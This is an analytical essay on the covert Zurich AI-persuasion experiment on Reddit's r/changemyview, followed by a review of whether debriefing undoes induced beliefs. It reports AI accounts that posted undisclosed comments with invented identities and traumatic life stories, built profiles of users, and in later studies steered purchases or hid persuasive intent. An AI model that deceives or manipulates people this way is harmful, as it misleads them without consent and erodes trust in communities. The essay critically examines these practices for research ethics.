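News reports concentrated on the three- to sixfold gap between the AI and the humans, but the team had randomised posts only among the three AI conditions. The comparison with humans is observational, and the two sets of comments differ in many ways besides who wrote them. The human figure includes hastily written replies, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The researchers tried to address some of these differences. They ranked the AI against individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised condition placed in the 99th percentile. They also report that the results held up after they adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared.

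Missing posts may also have skewed the results. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded the 583 that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. If posts by stubborn authors were more likely to disappear, the remaining authors would have been unusually easy to persuade. Assuming three groups of equal size, about 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. If none of the discarded posts had produced one, the overall rate would have been just under 7%, still more than twice the human figure. The deletions could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

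The comparison between AI conditions is better evidence, and it has received less attention. Personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones before rounding, or about two extra deltas if the groups were the same size. The team detected no benefit from the most intrusive step in the experiment, building a profile of each person from their past posts, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

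Posters did not rate their beliefs before and after reading, as participants in a consented experiment can, so a delta does not show how much a belief changed. The team also had no control group of posts without AI comments, so it could not calculate the AI's persuasive effect. A poster who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a human an hour later. Posters had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so their responses are a poor guide to how people react to unwanted propaganda.

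The invented life stories also make the result harder to interpret, because a high delta rate could reflect good arguments, moving lies or both. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments relied more on outside sources, relative to personal experience, than human counter-arguments did, so the lies may have mattered less than the examples suggest. They could not test this, or compare the three conditions, because the released archive doesn't show which model or condition produced each comment.

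Alpert and Adams add that some of the forum's users may have been bots, in which case the AI was partly persuading other AI. That is possible, but they don't estimate how often it happened.

The researchers also wrote that members never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, and took this as a hint of how well networks of AI accounts could blend in. Reddit, however, had caught 21 of the 34 accounts early on. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

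This is decent evidence that AI comments could pass as human on this forum and often win a delta. It is weak evidence of how much more persuasive the AI was than a person making a comparable effort, and no evidence of whether anyone's view had changed a week later. The 478 forum posts are also weak support for the researchers' claim that the AI was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

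### What the ethics committee advised, and what followed

In April 2024, the researchers asked their faculty's ethics committee to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. One of the project's four planned studies involved using chatbots in online forums. According to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

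Unlike an American review board, the committee could only advise, and the researchers were responsible for going ahead. They knowingly went against its advice on platform rules, since they later acknowledged to the moderators that they had broken the forum's ban on AI comments and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also maintained that the committee had approved the study and accepted that prior consent was impractical. This could also be true, because a committee can accept that consent is impractical and still want people to be told as much as possible.

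The CMV Mod Team disputes how much of the experiment the committee had seen. The moderators say the committee authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers then switched to personalised replies and replies from a specially trained model without consulting it again. If so, the committee's opinion did not cover two of the three conditions.

The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They did not tell members while they waited for an answer. On 26 April, 40 days after learning of the experiment and more than five months after the first comments, the moderators told members and published a list of accounts.

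The university replied that the committee had issued a formal warning to the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But the university also described the risks as minimal, argued that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate given their importance, and said it had no legal power to prevent publication.

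Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days, the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. The researchers apologised to the forum and said they had permanently stopped using the data, Research Live reported. The university also promised a fuller investigation. By late 2026, neither that investigation nor Reddit's demands seemed to have led to any public outcome.

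The moderators wanted the results withheld so that other researchers would have less to gain from doing the same thing. Withholding them is a real deterrent, but the draft had already circulated. Its success rates are now widely known, and outside researchers cannot check them against the full data. Publication would have rewarded the team, but it would also have exposed the comparison with humans to reviewers, who would probably have found the weaknesses in it.

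### The researchers' case for secrecy

The Zurich team's main argument was ecological validity, or how well a result carries over to ordinary life. Earlier studies had mostly used paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. In remarks that Ho quotes, the team argued that such experiments "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts". Propagandists won't ask for consent, so the team thought a realistic test couldn't either.

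The researchers also argued that their study did little damage. Members of r/changemyview want people to argue with them, and the AI accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments on a forum that receives around 7,000 a day. In a comment that appears in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they added that the same tools were already available to anyone who wanted to manipulate an election or incite hatred. On this view, a small, supervised test is worth the harm it causes if it persuades platforms to build better defences.

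More recent evidence supports part of this argument, that tests in people's daily lives can give very different answers from a survey session. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

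The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary), about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of hidden persuasion. On a policy question with two possible answers, those effects were equivalent to shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Researchers who had run only the open conversation would have greatly overestimated the effect of hidden persuasion in everyday use.

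The realistic test found the smaller effect, which counts against the Zurich team's alarm. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. If Kalla and Tadepalli are right, field tests are still valuable, but mainly as a check on exaggerated fears.

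Kalla's result also doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot could only try to persuade people when economic policy came up, which may not have been often, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that subject. Part of the difference probably comes from how much persuasion each group received.

The same weakness is worse in the Zurich design. All three of its conditions were covert, so the results can't show whether secrecy made the AI more persuasive, less so or neither. To measure that, the team would have needed a group of people who knew about the study, perhaps with a label on the AI accounts. Experiments with willing participants can vary what people know, and their results so far differ. Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that announcing the AI's aim did not detectably weaken its effect, whereas *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*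 (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

Members of r/changemyview had asked others to try to change their minds, so they weren't "unaware of persuasive attempts" either. They didn't know that they were in a study, that an AI had written the comment, or that the life story in it was invented. Those are important things to hide from someone, but hiding them does not reproduce the situation of a voter who thinks a chatbot is only answering a question.

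The argument about malicious users has some force, because it would be odd if only propagandists knew how well their methods worked. But while it supports studying the question, it doesn't by itself show that this experiment was a good way to do so. It also doesn't limit which harmful practices researchers may copy. Malicious users scam pensioners too, and few people would let a university do the same to find out how many pay.

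### What the critics object to

The most basic objection is that the researchers used people without their agreement. The CMV Mod Team wrote that members did not come to the forum to talk to AI or to be experimented on, and one moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but she regards informed consent as a cornerstone of ethical research.

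On the strict version of this view, the researchers wronged every member they used without permission, even if the comment was harmless and the member never thought about it again. The university's finding that the risks were minimal is therefore relevant only to the claim that the study did harm, and there the evidence is thin on both sides. The researchers measured deltas but did not measure distress, so no data supported the claim of little harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and argued that members' reactions were themselves evidence of harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Those reactions are real, but they came from people who chose to comment on a scandal, so it is hard to say how common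 they were.

The false identities drew criticism even from people who thought the research question was worthwhile. A member who has written about their own assault may answer a supposed fellow survivor with details they would never give to a stranger or a machine. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the team had also wronged the marginalised groups it impersonated by misrepresenting them. If an AI posing as a Black man tells a forum what Black men think of a protest movement, readers get a false impression of a group whose members had no part in the conversation.

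A defender of covert tests could concede this point and still defend the method. The team could have told its models not to invent biographies, and deleted any comment that contained one. The experiment would then have measured how persuasive undisclosed AI arguments are without invented biographies, which is arguably more useful to know.

Damage to the forum is harder to avoid through better study design. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. In part, the researchers' disclosure revealed a weakness that malicious users could already exploit, and members may be better off with less trust if hidden bots are common. But the team also added to the number of hidden bots to study them, and a forum where people admit they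 were wrong depends on a good deal of trust. Comparing posts and deltas before and after 26 April 2025 would give some idea of the damage, though other changes on Reddit would make the comparison less clear.

The experiment fell furthest behind the consented studies in its debriefing. The moderators told members through a public post, which was at best a standard debriefing and reached only those who happened to see it. Nobody went through the individual comments to say which claims were false. The researchers knew which accounts they had replied to, so they could have sent each poster a private correction.

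The researchers couldn't have done the same for everyone else who read the comments. By their own count, their accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, a reputation score that reflects other members' votes. Many other people must therefore have read the comments, but the team had no list of them, and readers who never voted or replied left no trace. The moderators at first left the comments up so that members could see what the AI had told them, but Reddit then removed them, which made correction harder still. The removal protected new readers, but earlier ones now have to search an archive to find out whether a story they remember was invented.

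The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi described this problem before the Zurich study, in *Ethics in field experimentation* (2020). They argue that researchers now intervene in public life, often without consent, notice or follow-up. Even researchers who obey the existing rules, they say, are following principles developed for controlled settings, where it is clear who is taking part. Those principles offer little protection to the wider society around the participants, and McDermott and Hatemi call for new norms that protect it. In Zurich's case, a review that considered only the people who posted would have missed the silent readers and the forum itself.

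In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed the news feeds of more than 689,000 users to find out whether emotions spread between people online. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts went on to write more negative posts themselves, and those who saw fewer gloomy posts wrote more positive ones. The effect was tiny, but the study caused a large outcry. Its defenders argued that users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they joined. That falls well short of informed consent, because nobody reading the policy would have learned about an experiment on their mood. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, concluded that its review board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

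Alpert and Adams consider the Zurich study worse because it was more personal and more political, and it broke the platform's rules. The comparison is fair, and the Zurich team also wrote new posts and lied in them, whereas Facebook changed which real posts people saw. On the other hand, Facebook's users had gone online to see what their friends were doing and had not invited anyone to change them.

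According to the coalition, companies cited fears of unethical research after the Facebook case when they restricted outside researchers' access, while they continued to experiment on their own users. Such a scandal can therefore reduce what the public learns about online persuasion, even if the researchers meant to increase it.

### Could a review board have waived consent?

The American conditions for waiving consent would not normally bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful standard for judging the Zurich design. Some parts of it would have met them more easily than others.

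Whether an experiment meets the minimal-risk condition depends on the topic. One thread in the archive concerned the quality of Costco's roast chicken, and a board could reasonably decide that an AI comment there exposes people to no more risk than daily life does. That would be much harder to argue for a thread on rape in which an AI invents an assault. The team's automatic screening removed posts that were too recent but did not check for painful topics. A board could have asked the team to exclude those topics as well, with very little loss to the science.

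The researchers had a reasonable case that asking for consent was impracticable, since a request just before each reply would have revealed the study. It is less clear that they needed identifiable information. Researchers can't study personalisation without personal details, so the personalised condition needed them if personalisation is the question. If the question is whether hidden AI comments persuade people, the generic condition answers it without profiling anyone.

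The design probably fails the condition on rights and welfare. Members had joined a forum whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI, and the team broke those rules. A forum rule is arguably not a legal right, but Reddit claimed that the experiment also violated its user agreement. A board that took members' welfare seriously would also have to consider the false stories, the profiling and the lack of individual corrections together.

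A narrower experiment would have been easier to defend. The researchers could have removed most of the risk by using only the generic condition, banning invented biographies, keeping to low-stakes topics like chicken and sending every author a private explanation within a day. The people under study would still have been unaware of the experiment at the time. It would still have broken the forum's ban on AI comments, which only the community or its moderators could have lifted.

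### Would asking the community have spoiled the test?

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. This is plausible if disclosure means labeling each comment. It is a less convincing reason for not approaching the moderators beforehand, because they would not have had to tell members which comments came from an AI.

Other researchers had already worked with the same forum. For *Thread With Caution* (2022), a study of a tool that helps people notice when an online discussion is becoming tense, the team first contacted the moderators, who agreed as a group. The team and the moderators wrote a public announcement together, and during the study the moderators passed members' questions to the researchers and posted the answers. This shows that the moderators were approachable, and they told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers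 who explain their plans beforehand. Because the experiment did not depend on surprise, it does not prove that a persuasion study would still have worked after an announcement.

A general announcement might have kept most of the realism. The moderators could have told members that an AI would write some comments over the coming year for research, offered a way to opt out, and withheld the dates and account names. Members would have become a little more suspicious of every comment, human or AI. The researchers could have estimated this effect by checking whether human replies earned fewer deltas after the announcement. If the rate barely changed, the announcement had probably not affected behaviour much, whereas a sharp fall would have shown how fragile trust is on such forums.

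Researchers could also recruit individuals instead of a whole community. People could agree months in advance to take part in unspecified studies that might involve deception, and then more or less forget about it. Volunteers may differ from other users. Silent readers in a public forum still wouldn't have consented, so this works best in private conversations. It could be combined with a design like Kalla's, in which people use a chatbot that the experimenter controls. A milder version is to hide only who is talking. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people consented to take part but did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI.

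In Zurich's case, though, the moderators have said they would have refused, so an announcement would have prevented the experiment before it could bias the results. The researchers treated consent as a source of bias to avoid, but at the level of the community the obstacle was refusal. A refusal makes an experiment impossible in that place, which is different from making it uninformative, and a board should not accept it as proof that asking was impracticable. The researchers could have found or built a willing forum and accepted that its members might be less wary of AI than the people on r/changemyview.

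## Whether debriefing reverses induced beliefs and choices

Supporters of safeguarded testing rely on debriefing to undo an AI's effects on participants, and critics of the Zurich team complained that the team corrected nobody individually. Both sides assume that corrections work. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1960s, and in most of the early studies part of the deception's effect remained after an ordinary debriefing. Results from newer studies differ sharply, although much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people were told and how researchers measured the result.

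### Why a belief can outlive its correction

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated it with false feedback. They gave people an unfamiliar task and told each of them, at random, that they had done better than the average student, worse, or about as well. Some participants then received no debriefing, others learned that their feedback had been random, much as in a standard debriefing, and the rest received a more detailed explanation called a process debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus (2021) report in *What happens after debriefing?* that the false feedback still affected people after the standard debriefing, and that the process debriefing removed more of the effect.

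When an induced belief survives debriefing, it is probably because people build on what they hear. Someone told that she scored well on a task may remember other occasions when she was perceptive, and she still has those memories after learning that the score was invented. People have many chances to do this in a conversation with an AI, because they type out reasons of their own. A debriefing that rebuts only the AI's claims could miss those reasons.

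In a closely related problem, which psychologists call continued influence, people keep using information after someone has withdrawn it. In one well-known experiment, people read a fictional news report about a fire, learn that the report of arson was wrong, and still blame arson. Similarly, inadmissible evidence can affect jurors' verdicts even after a judge tells them to disregard it.

Unlike a newspaper's correction, a debriefing also comes from a researcher who has just admitted to misleading the participants, so they may reasonably wonder whether it is another trick.

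### Standard debriefings after political misinformation

Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested how much these problems matter in practice by repeating two earlier misinformation experiments, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on election fraud, with 1,827 participants. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw the misinformation, answered questions about their beliefs and then read the debriefing, which is the usual order. Another read the debriefing before answering. A third saw harmless material instead of the misinformation and answered the same questions.

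Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had seen the misinformation but not yet read the debriefing than among those who had seen the harmless material. Among people who had read the debriefing, it was still 8.4 points higher, so the debriefing removed about 41% of the effect.

These percentages are very uncertain. The debriefing lowered hesitancy by 5.9 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 13 points for the reduction, so the debriefing could have done nothing or removed nearly all of the effect.

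The residual effect is better established, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points. The experiment therefore shows that the standard debriefing did not fully remove the effect, but it can't show how much the debriefing helped. Clayton and colleagues had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check, so the remaining effect probably didn't come from people who were barely reading.

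A review board would still need to know how long the 8.4 points lasted. Participants answered within minutes of reading the misinformation, so the result can't show whether such a study would meet the federal exemption's condition on lasting impact. But a researcher planning to use a similar notice after a vaccine study could no longer assume that it would remove the effect.

The election experiment is harder to interpret. The misinformation had no detectable effect across the whole sample, so the debriefing had no measured effect to reverse. Among Republicans, who already tended to trust elections less, the debriefing failed on several measures. That fits the vaccine result, but it comes from one subgroup.

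Clayton and colleagues then tried the same design on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This time, standard debriefings worked fairly consistently among 1,739 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Every estimate pointed towards more accurate beliefs after debriefing.

Their explanation is that few people have strong prior beliefs about toilets. Someone who already distrusts vaccines has a reason to keep believing a story that supports that distrust, but most people have no such reason to keep believing the toilet myth. This is plausible, but the political and non-political experiments used different pools of participants, so topic was not the only difference between them.

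The questions may also have differed in difficulty. The direction in which water drains is a single fact that a correction can settle. Hesitancy about a vaccine may rest on many considerations, so a person can accept that one story was false and remain uneasy about the injection. Debriefing could therefore correct the fact but still leave the person more hesitant than before.

### The improved debriefing

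Clayton and colleagues first tried to make debriefing more effective by doing it as soon as people had answered the questions, instead of at the end of the survey. This worked only among Democrats and had no reliable effect in the full sample.

They then combined an immediate debriefing with two other changes. Participants read an extensive correction of the claim they had seen, written in the style of a newspaper fact-check. They also had to click a button affirming that they knew they had seen false information for the research. A sentence next to the button stated what was wrong with the claim.

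In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 participants, this improved debriefing raised the accuracy of people's beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. That is about 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect for an intervention made up of a few paragraphs and a button. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect in either experiment. Participants who received the improved version ended up better informed than they would otherwise have been, so it did more than cancel the misinformation.

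People had just clicked a button to say that the claim was false, so some of this gain may be compliance, as with the third rating that Costello and colleagues collected. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change in belief is sincere and whether it lasts. They also tested the changes to the debriefing as a package, so a researcher who can't use all of them doesn't know which to keep. The early-debriefing experiment suggests that the fact-check or the button produced most of the gain.

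A stronger debriefing also has to be accurate, because it does more damage if it overstates the case. In one statement, participants affirmed that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab. Whether the virus escaped from a lab is still disputed, and a participant could easily read the statement as settling that broader question.

### Naming the false detail

Greenspan and Loftus tested debriefing on a topic that hardly anyone has an opinion about. They showed students a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet while a woman in a grey jacket creates a distraction. Some students then answered leading questions. One mentioned the woman's red jacket, and another implied that the thief had taken a camera.

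In their first study, with 373 students, a research assistant read a typical debriefing aloud to everyone in the misinformation group, explaining that the study had contained misinformation and why the deception was necessary. About five days later, 75% of the students who had originally accepted the red jacket and 63% of those who had accepted the camera still gave the same answer. Their confidence had fallen somewhat, so the debriefing may have caused some doubt.

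The second study, with 439 students, included people who had seen no misinformation and people who had received no debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus also wrote an enhanced debriefing that described how memory errors arise, assured students that they are normal, and explained their consequences, such as eyewitnesses identifying the wrong person. It named the stolen item as one of the false details but did not mention the jacket.

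The table gives the share of students who accepted each false detail at first and still gave it as their answer about eight days later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item, which the enhanced debriefing named | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket colour, which it did not name | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The same students read the same explanation of how memory goes wrong, but it helped them almost exclusively with the detail it named. For the stolen item, the enhanced debriefing left no statistically detectable difference between students who had received the misinformation and those who had not. For the jacket, a difference remained under all three conditions.

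The typical debriefing failed to correct misinformation about the colour of a stranger's jacket, which has nothing to do with politics. This is evidence against the theory that standard debriefings fail because people have strong political beliefs. The students knew that something they had heard was false, but not which part. A debriefing about a toilet myth should avoid this problem, because the participant can tell which claim it refers to.

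*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*, a preprint with 896 American participants, reports a similar contrast for news stories. The researchers compared no debriefing, a standard debriefing, and a specific one with fact-checks and links to sources. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in false news.

The standard version also slightly reduced belief in true news. A general warning that some stories were false gives people a reason to doubt the accurate ones too. A vague notice may therefore do some harm without achieving its main purpose, and a board should consider this before treating one as a harmless minimum.

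In Greenspan and Loftus's second study, students rated their experience more highly after the enhanced debriefing than after the typical one, mainly because they felt they had learned more, although researchers sometimes worry that a thorough debriefing will annoy people. In the preprint, both kinds of debriefing made people see the study as more transparent and feel less manipulated. The vague version therefore improved participants' opinion of the study without correcting what they believed, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a debriefing has worked.

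### Follow-ups after a week and six months

The most encouraging results come from a group of mostly Irish researchers who gave detailed debriefings and contacted participants again later. For *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) recruited readers of an Irish news website in May 2020 and showed each of them two of four invented stories about COVID-19. The stories were that chilli peppers might slow the virus, that coffee drinkers had milder symptoms, that a drug company was ignoring complications from its vaccine, and that the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, the firm that misused Facebook data.

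Straight afterwards, participants saw their two false stories again, each with some accurate information on the subject and a statement that the researchers had made the story up. A week later, 1,547 people rated all four stories. Average belief in the false stories had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. The share of false stories that people claimed to remember from the news had fallen from 12% to 7%.

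Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant because they were unwilling to leave people misinformed at the height of a pandemic. Instead of using an undebriefed control group, they compared stories that a participant had seen and that the debriefing had corrected with stories that were new to that participant in the second survey. They assigned the stories at random, so the comparison is fair.

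A week after the debriefing, people rated the believability of the false stories it had corrected at 19 out of 100, and that of false stories they had never seen at 22. This is close to what an ethics board would hope for, and it is evidence against a "sleeper effect", in which people forget the correction before they forget the falsehood.

Averaged across the four stories, however, participants claimed to remember about 9% of the corrected stories from outside the experiment, compared with 5% of the new ones. They may have been remembering the experiment and mistaking it for the news. Most of those who remembered a story no longer believed it, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes an experiment with doctored videos in which debriefing likewise undid the effect on what people believed they had done, but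 only part of the effect on what they seemed to remember.

Belief in the app story was the most persistent. At the end of the second survey, Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone again on all four stories and immediately asked what they believed. 5% still believed the chilli pepper story, but about 22% still believed the app story, even though they had just read that the researchers invented it. Debriefing worked well on average across the four stories, but a team planning to test a plausible and worrying falsehood should expect it to fail more often than average.

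The researchers also asked about people's plans, including whether they intended to get vaccinated or download the app. A week later, people who had seen the vaccine story were just as willing to be vaccinated as people who had not. This is reassuring, but the original stories had only small and inconsistent effects on plans. Reading about the app's supposed link to Cambridge Analytica, for example, had reduced intentions to download it by about 5%. The debriefing was therefore not tested on changes nearly as large as those Costello and colleagues produced with an AI.

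Participants who returned may also have been unusually easy to correct. Of the 4,228 people who completed the first survey, 41% completed the second. Someone who came to believe that the researchers were hiding the truth about vaccines would have had little reason to give them an email address.

In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) contacted 630 participants six months after showing them fabricated political stories and debriefing them, and compared them with 474 new recruits. The returning participants were less likely to report false memories, both of the stories they had seen before and of new false stories. This suggests that a detailed debriefing can work even when the false stories are political.

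The study gives decent evidence that participants were not worse off six months later, but much weaker evidence that the debriefing was responsible. Greene and Murphy point out that six months is long enough for an uncorrected story to fade by itself. The participants who volunteered to come back may also differ in memory, caution or interest in the news from the new recruits they were compared with.

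### Reversing an invented childhood memory

In one striking case, debriefing reversed people's belief in a childhood event that never happened. For *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a relative of each of the 123 participants, usually their mother, supplied details of their childhood. The researchers used these to write a false story in which the participant got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. They mixed it with three true stories and interviewed each participant twice, encouraging them to recall more.

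By the end of the second interview, 17 participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 64 believed it had happened without remembering it. After the interviewer explained over video, slowly and sympathetically, that the researchers had made the story up, only eight people still said they believed it.

Three days later, eight of the 101 who answered a follow-up survey believed the event had happened. The number who claimed to remember it had dropped to six, and four of those six no longer believed it had happened. The two who both remembered and believed it seemed to be thinking of a different occasion when they got lost, so their mothers may have forgotten a real event.

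To keep politeness from inflating this result, the researchers had a senior researcher who had not met the participants send the follow-up survey, so that respondents would not worry about disappointing the friendly interviewer. Even so, 17% of respondents said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer earlier in the study, so some of the beliefs that the debriefing removed may never have been sincere.

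An invented memory is also easier to retract than a political claim in one respect. The researchers wrote the story, so they know it was false, and no newspaper or political party is telling the participant otherwise. A participant falsely told that a vaccine is dangerous can find other people who agree as soon as the session ends.

Greene, Ryan and colleagues also describe a separate study in which researchers used stronger suggestion to implant childhood memories, then taught participants how such memories can form. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered the false event. Some of those events may really have happened, since the researchers had chosen plausible ones, but the result is a reason for caution about three-day follow-ups.

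### Giving up a choice after the debriefing

The studies above mostly measured what people said they believed, remembered or planned. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book that they expected to receive after the study. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

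Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and 22% of them chose one. Others talked to an AI instructed to steer them towards the sponsored books, and 61% chose one. The AI praised these books warmly and tended to describe the alternatives in flat or discouraging terms, although it rarely stated outright falsehoods.

Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar. Next, Salvi and colleagues explained the purpose of the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. If people had felt tricked into a bad choice, many should have taken the dollar.

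Few did. The table shows the share of all participants in each group who kept their book before and after the debriefing.

| How the books were promoted | Kept the book before | Kept it after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| AI chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| AI chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
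| AI chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| AI chat with persuasion that the AI was told to conceal | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

A fall of 5 percentage points understates how often people gave up their book, because most participants had taken the dollar the first time and had no book to give up. In the three groups where the AI argued for sponsored books, 461 people initially kept their book, and 73 of them (16%) gave it up after the debriefing. On the search page, 10 out of 133 (about 8%) did. Learning about the AI's persuasion probably changed some minds, but roughly five out of six people in the AI groups still kept their book.

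Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI had produced real conviction. They may be right, but people could also have resented the sales pitch and still wanted the book. The figures also combine people who picked a sponsored book with people who resisted the AI and picked another, and the debriefing gave the second group no reason to reject their choice.

The choice between a book and a dollar was also a crude test of whether debriefing reverses the AI's influence. The AI had changed which book people picked, but the debriefing didn't offer them a different book, and it didn't correct the lukewarm descriptions of the books the AI had talked down. A better test would show participants neutral descriptions of all the books they had seen and let them choose again. If half of them switched, the debriefing would have undone a good deal of the persuasion, even though hardly anyone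 wanted the dollar.

The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to test AI persuasion on purchases or donations. Telling people that someone influenced them doesn't necessarily return them to the choice they would have made alone. When real money is involved, researchers may have to offer a refund or a chance to choose again as well as an explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the studies. "Specific" means that the debriefing identified and corrected the particular falsehood.

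| Study | Subject | Debriefing | When researchers asked again | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues, first experiments | Vaccines, elections | Standard | Same session | People who saw no misinformation, and people not yet debriefed |
| Clayton and colleagues, improved version | Political claims | Specific, with an affirmation | Same session | People with a standard debriefing or no correction |
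| Greenspan and Loftus, second study | Details of a video | None, typical, or specific for one detail | About eight days | People who received no misinformation |
| Greene and Murphy | COVID-19 stories | Specific | One week | Stories new to the participant |
| Murphy and colleagues | Political stories | Specific | Six months | New recruits |
| Greene, Ryan and colleagues | A childhood event | Specific, in person by video | Minutes, then three days | The same people before debriefing |

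The type of debriefing best explains the differences in results. Whenever researchers identified the falsehood and explained what was wrong with it, average belief fell substantially, whether the subject was COVID-19, a theft or a childhood shopping trip. General notices worked poorly for both vaccines and jackets. The best evidence that the type of debriefing matters is the comparison between the stolen item and the jacket, because the same people answered questions about both on the same day.

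The topic seems to matter too, but probably less than Clayton and colleagues' first experiments suggest. They found a standard debriefing adequate for trivial myths and inadequate for political claims, but their improved debriefing worked on political claims. Belief in the story about the tracing app also persisted far more after a specific correction than belief in the one about chilli peppers. Contested topics need a better debriefing, and a minority may keep believing a plausible claim about privacy or safety whatever the researchers do.

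The effect of delay is harder to determine, because no study measured the same people's beliefs at several points with and without a correction. The improved debriefing and the corrective AI conversation that Costello and colleagues used both have only same-session results. The encouraging results after a week or more come from studies of brief fake news stories, which influenced people much less than a tailored argument with an AI can.

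Some results also look more contradictory than they are because the studies used different comparison groups. Clayton and colleagues found that debriefed people were still worse off than people who had never seen the misinformation, while Greene, Ryan and colleagues found that people believed it less after the debriefing than before. The same debriefing can produce both results. In the vaccine experiment, hesitancy was 5.9 points lower with the debriefing than without it, which researchers comparing people before and after might have reported as a success, but 8.4 points of the effect remained.

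Researchers can measure the effect that remains after debriefing by comparing debriefed participants with people who never saw the falsehood, which leaves no one uncorrected. This comparison matters more to a board that wants to know whether participants will be harmed than a comparison with an uncorrected group.

Greene and colleagues reviewed misinformation papers and found that most did not mention debriefing and almost none assessed whether it worked. The omission continues in newer work on AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI that secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. After revealing the aim, the researchers asked participants to judge the advice again and say whether they still planned to act on it. They did not ask again about the belief that the AI had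 tried to change, although participants had already answered that question twice and could have done so again in a few seconds.

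## Whether consent and disclosure change the effect being measured

Telling participants about an experiment beforehand, rather than in a debriefing afterward, can change its results. Someone who reads that a chatbot has instructions to change her mind may argue back harder than someone who thinks it is only answering questions. If ethics rules require researchers to disclose such facts, their results may be a poor guide to how much an AI can influence people who don't know them.

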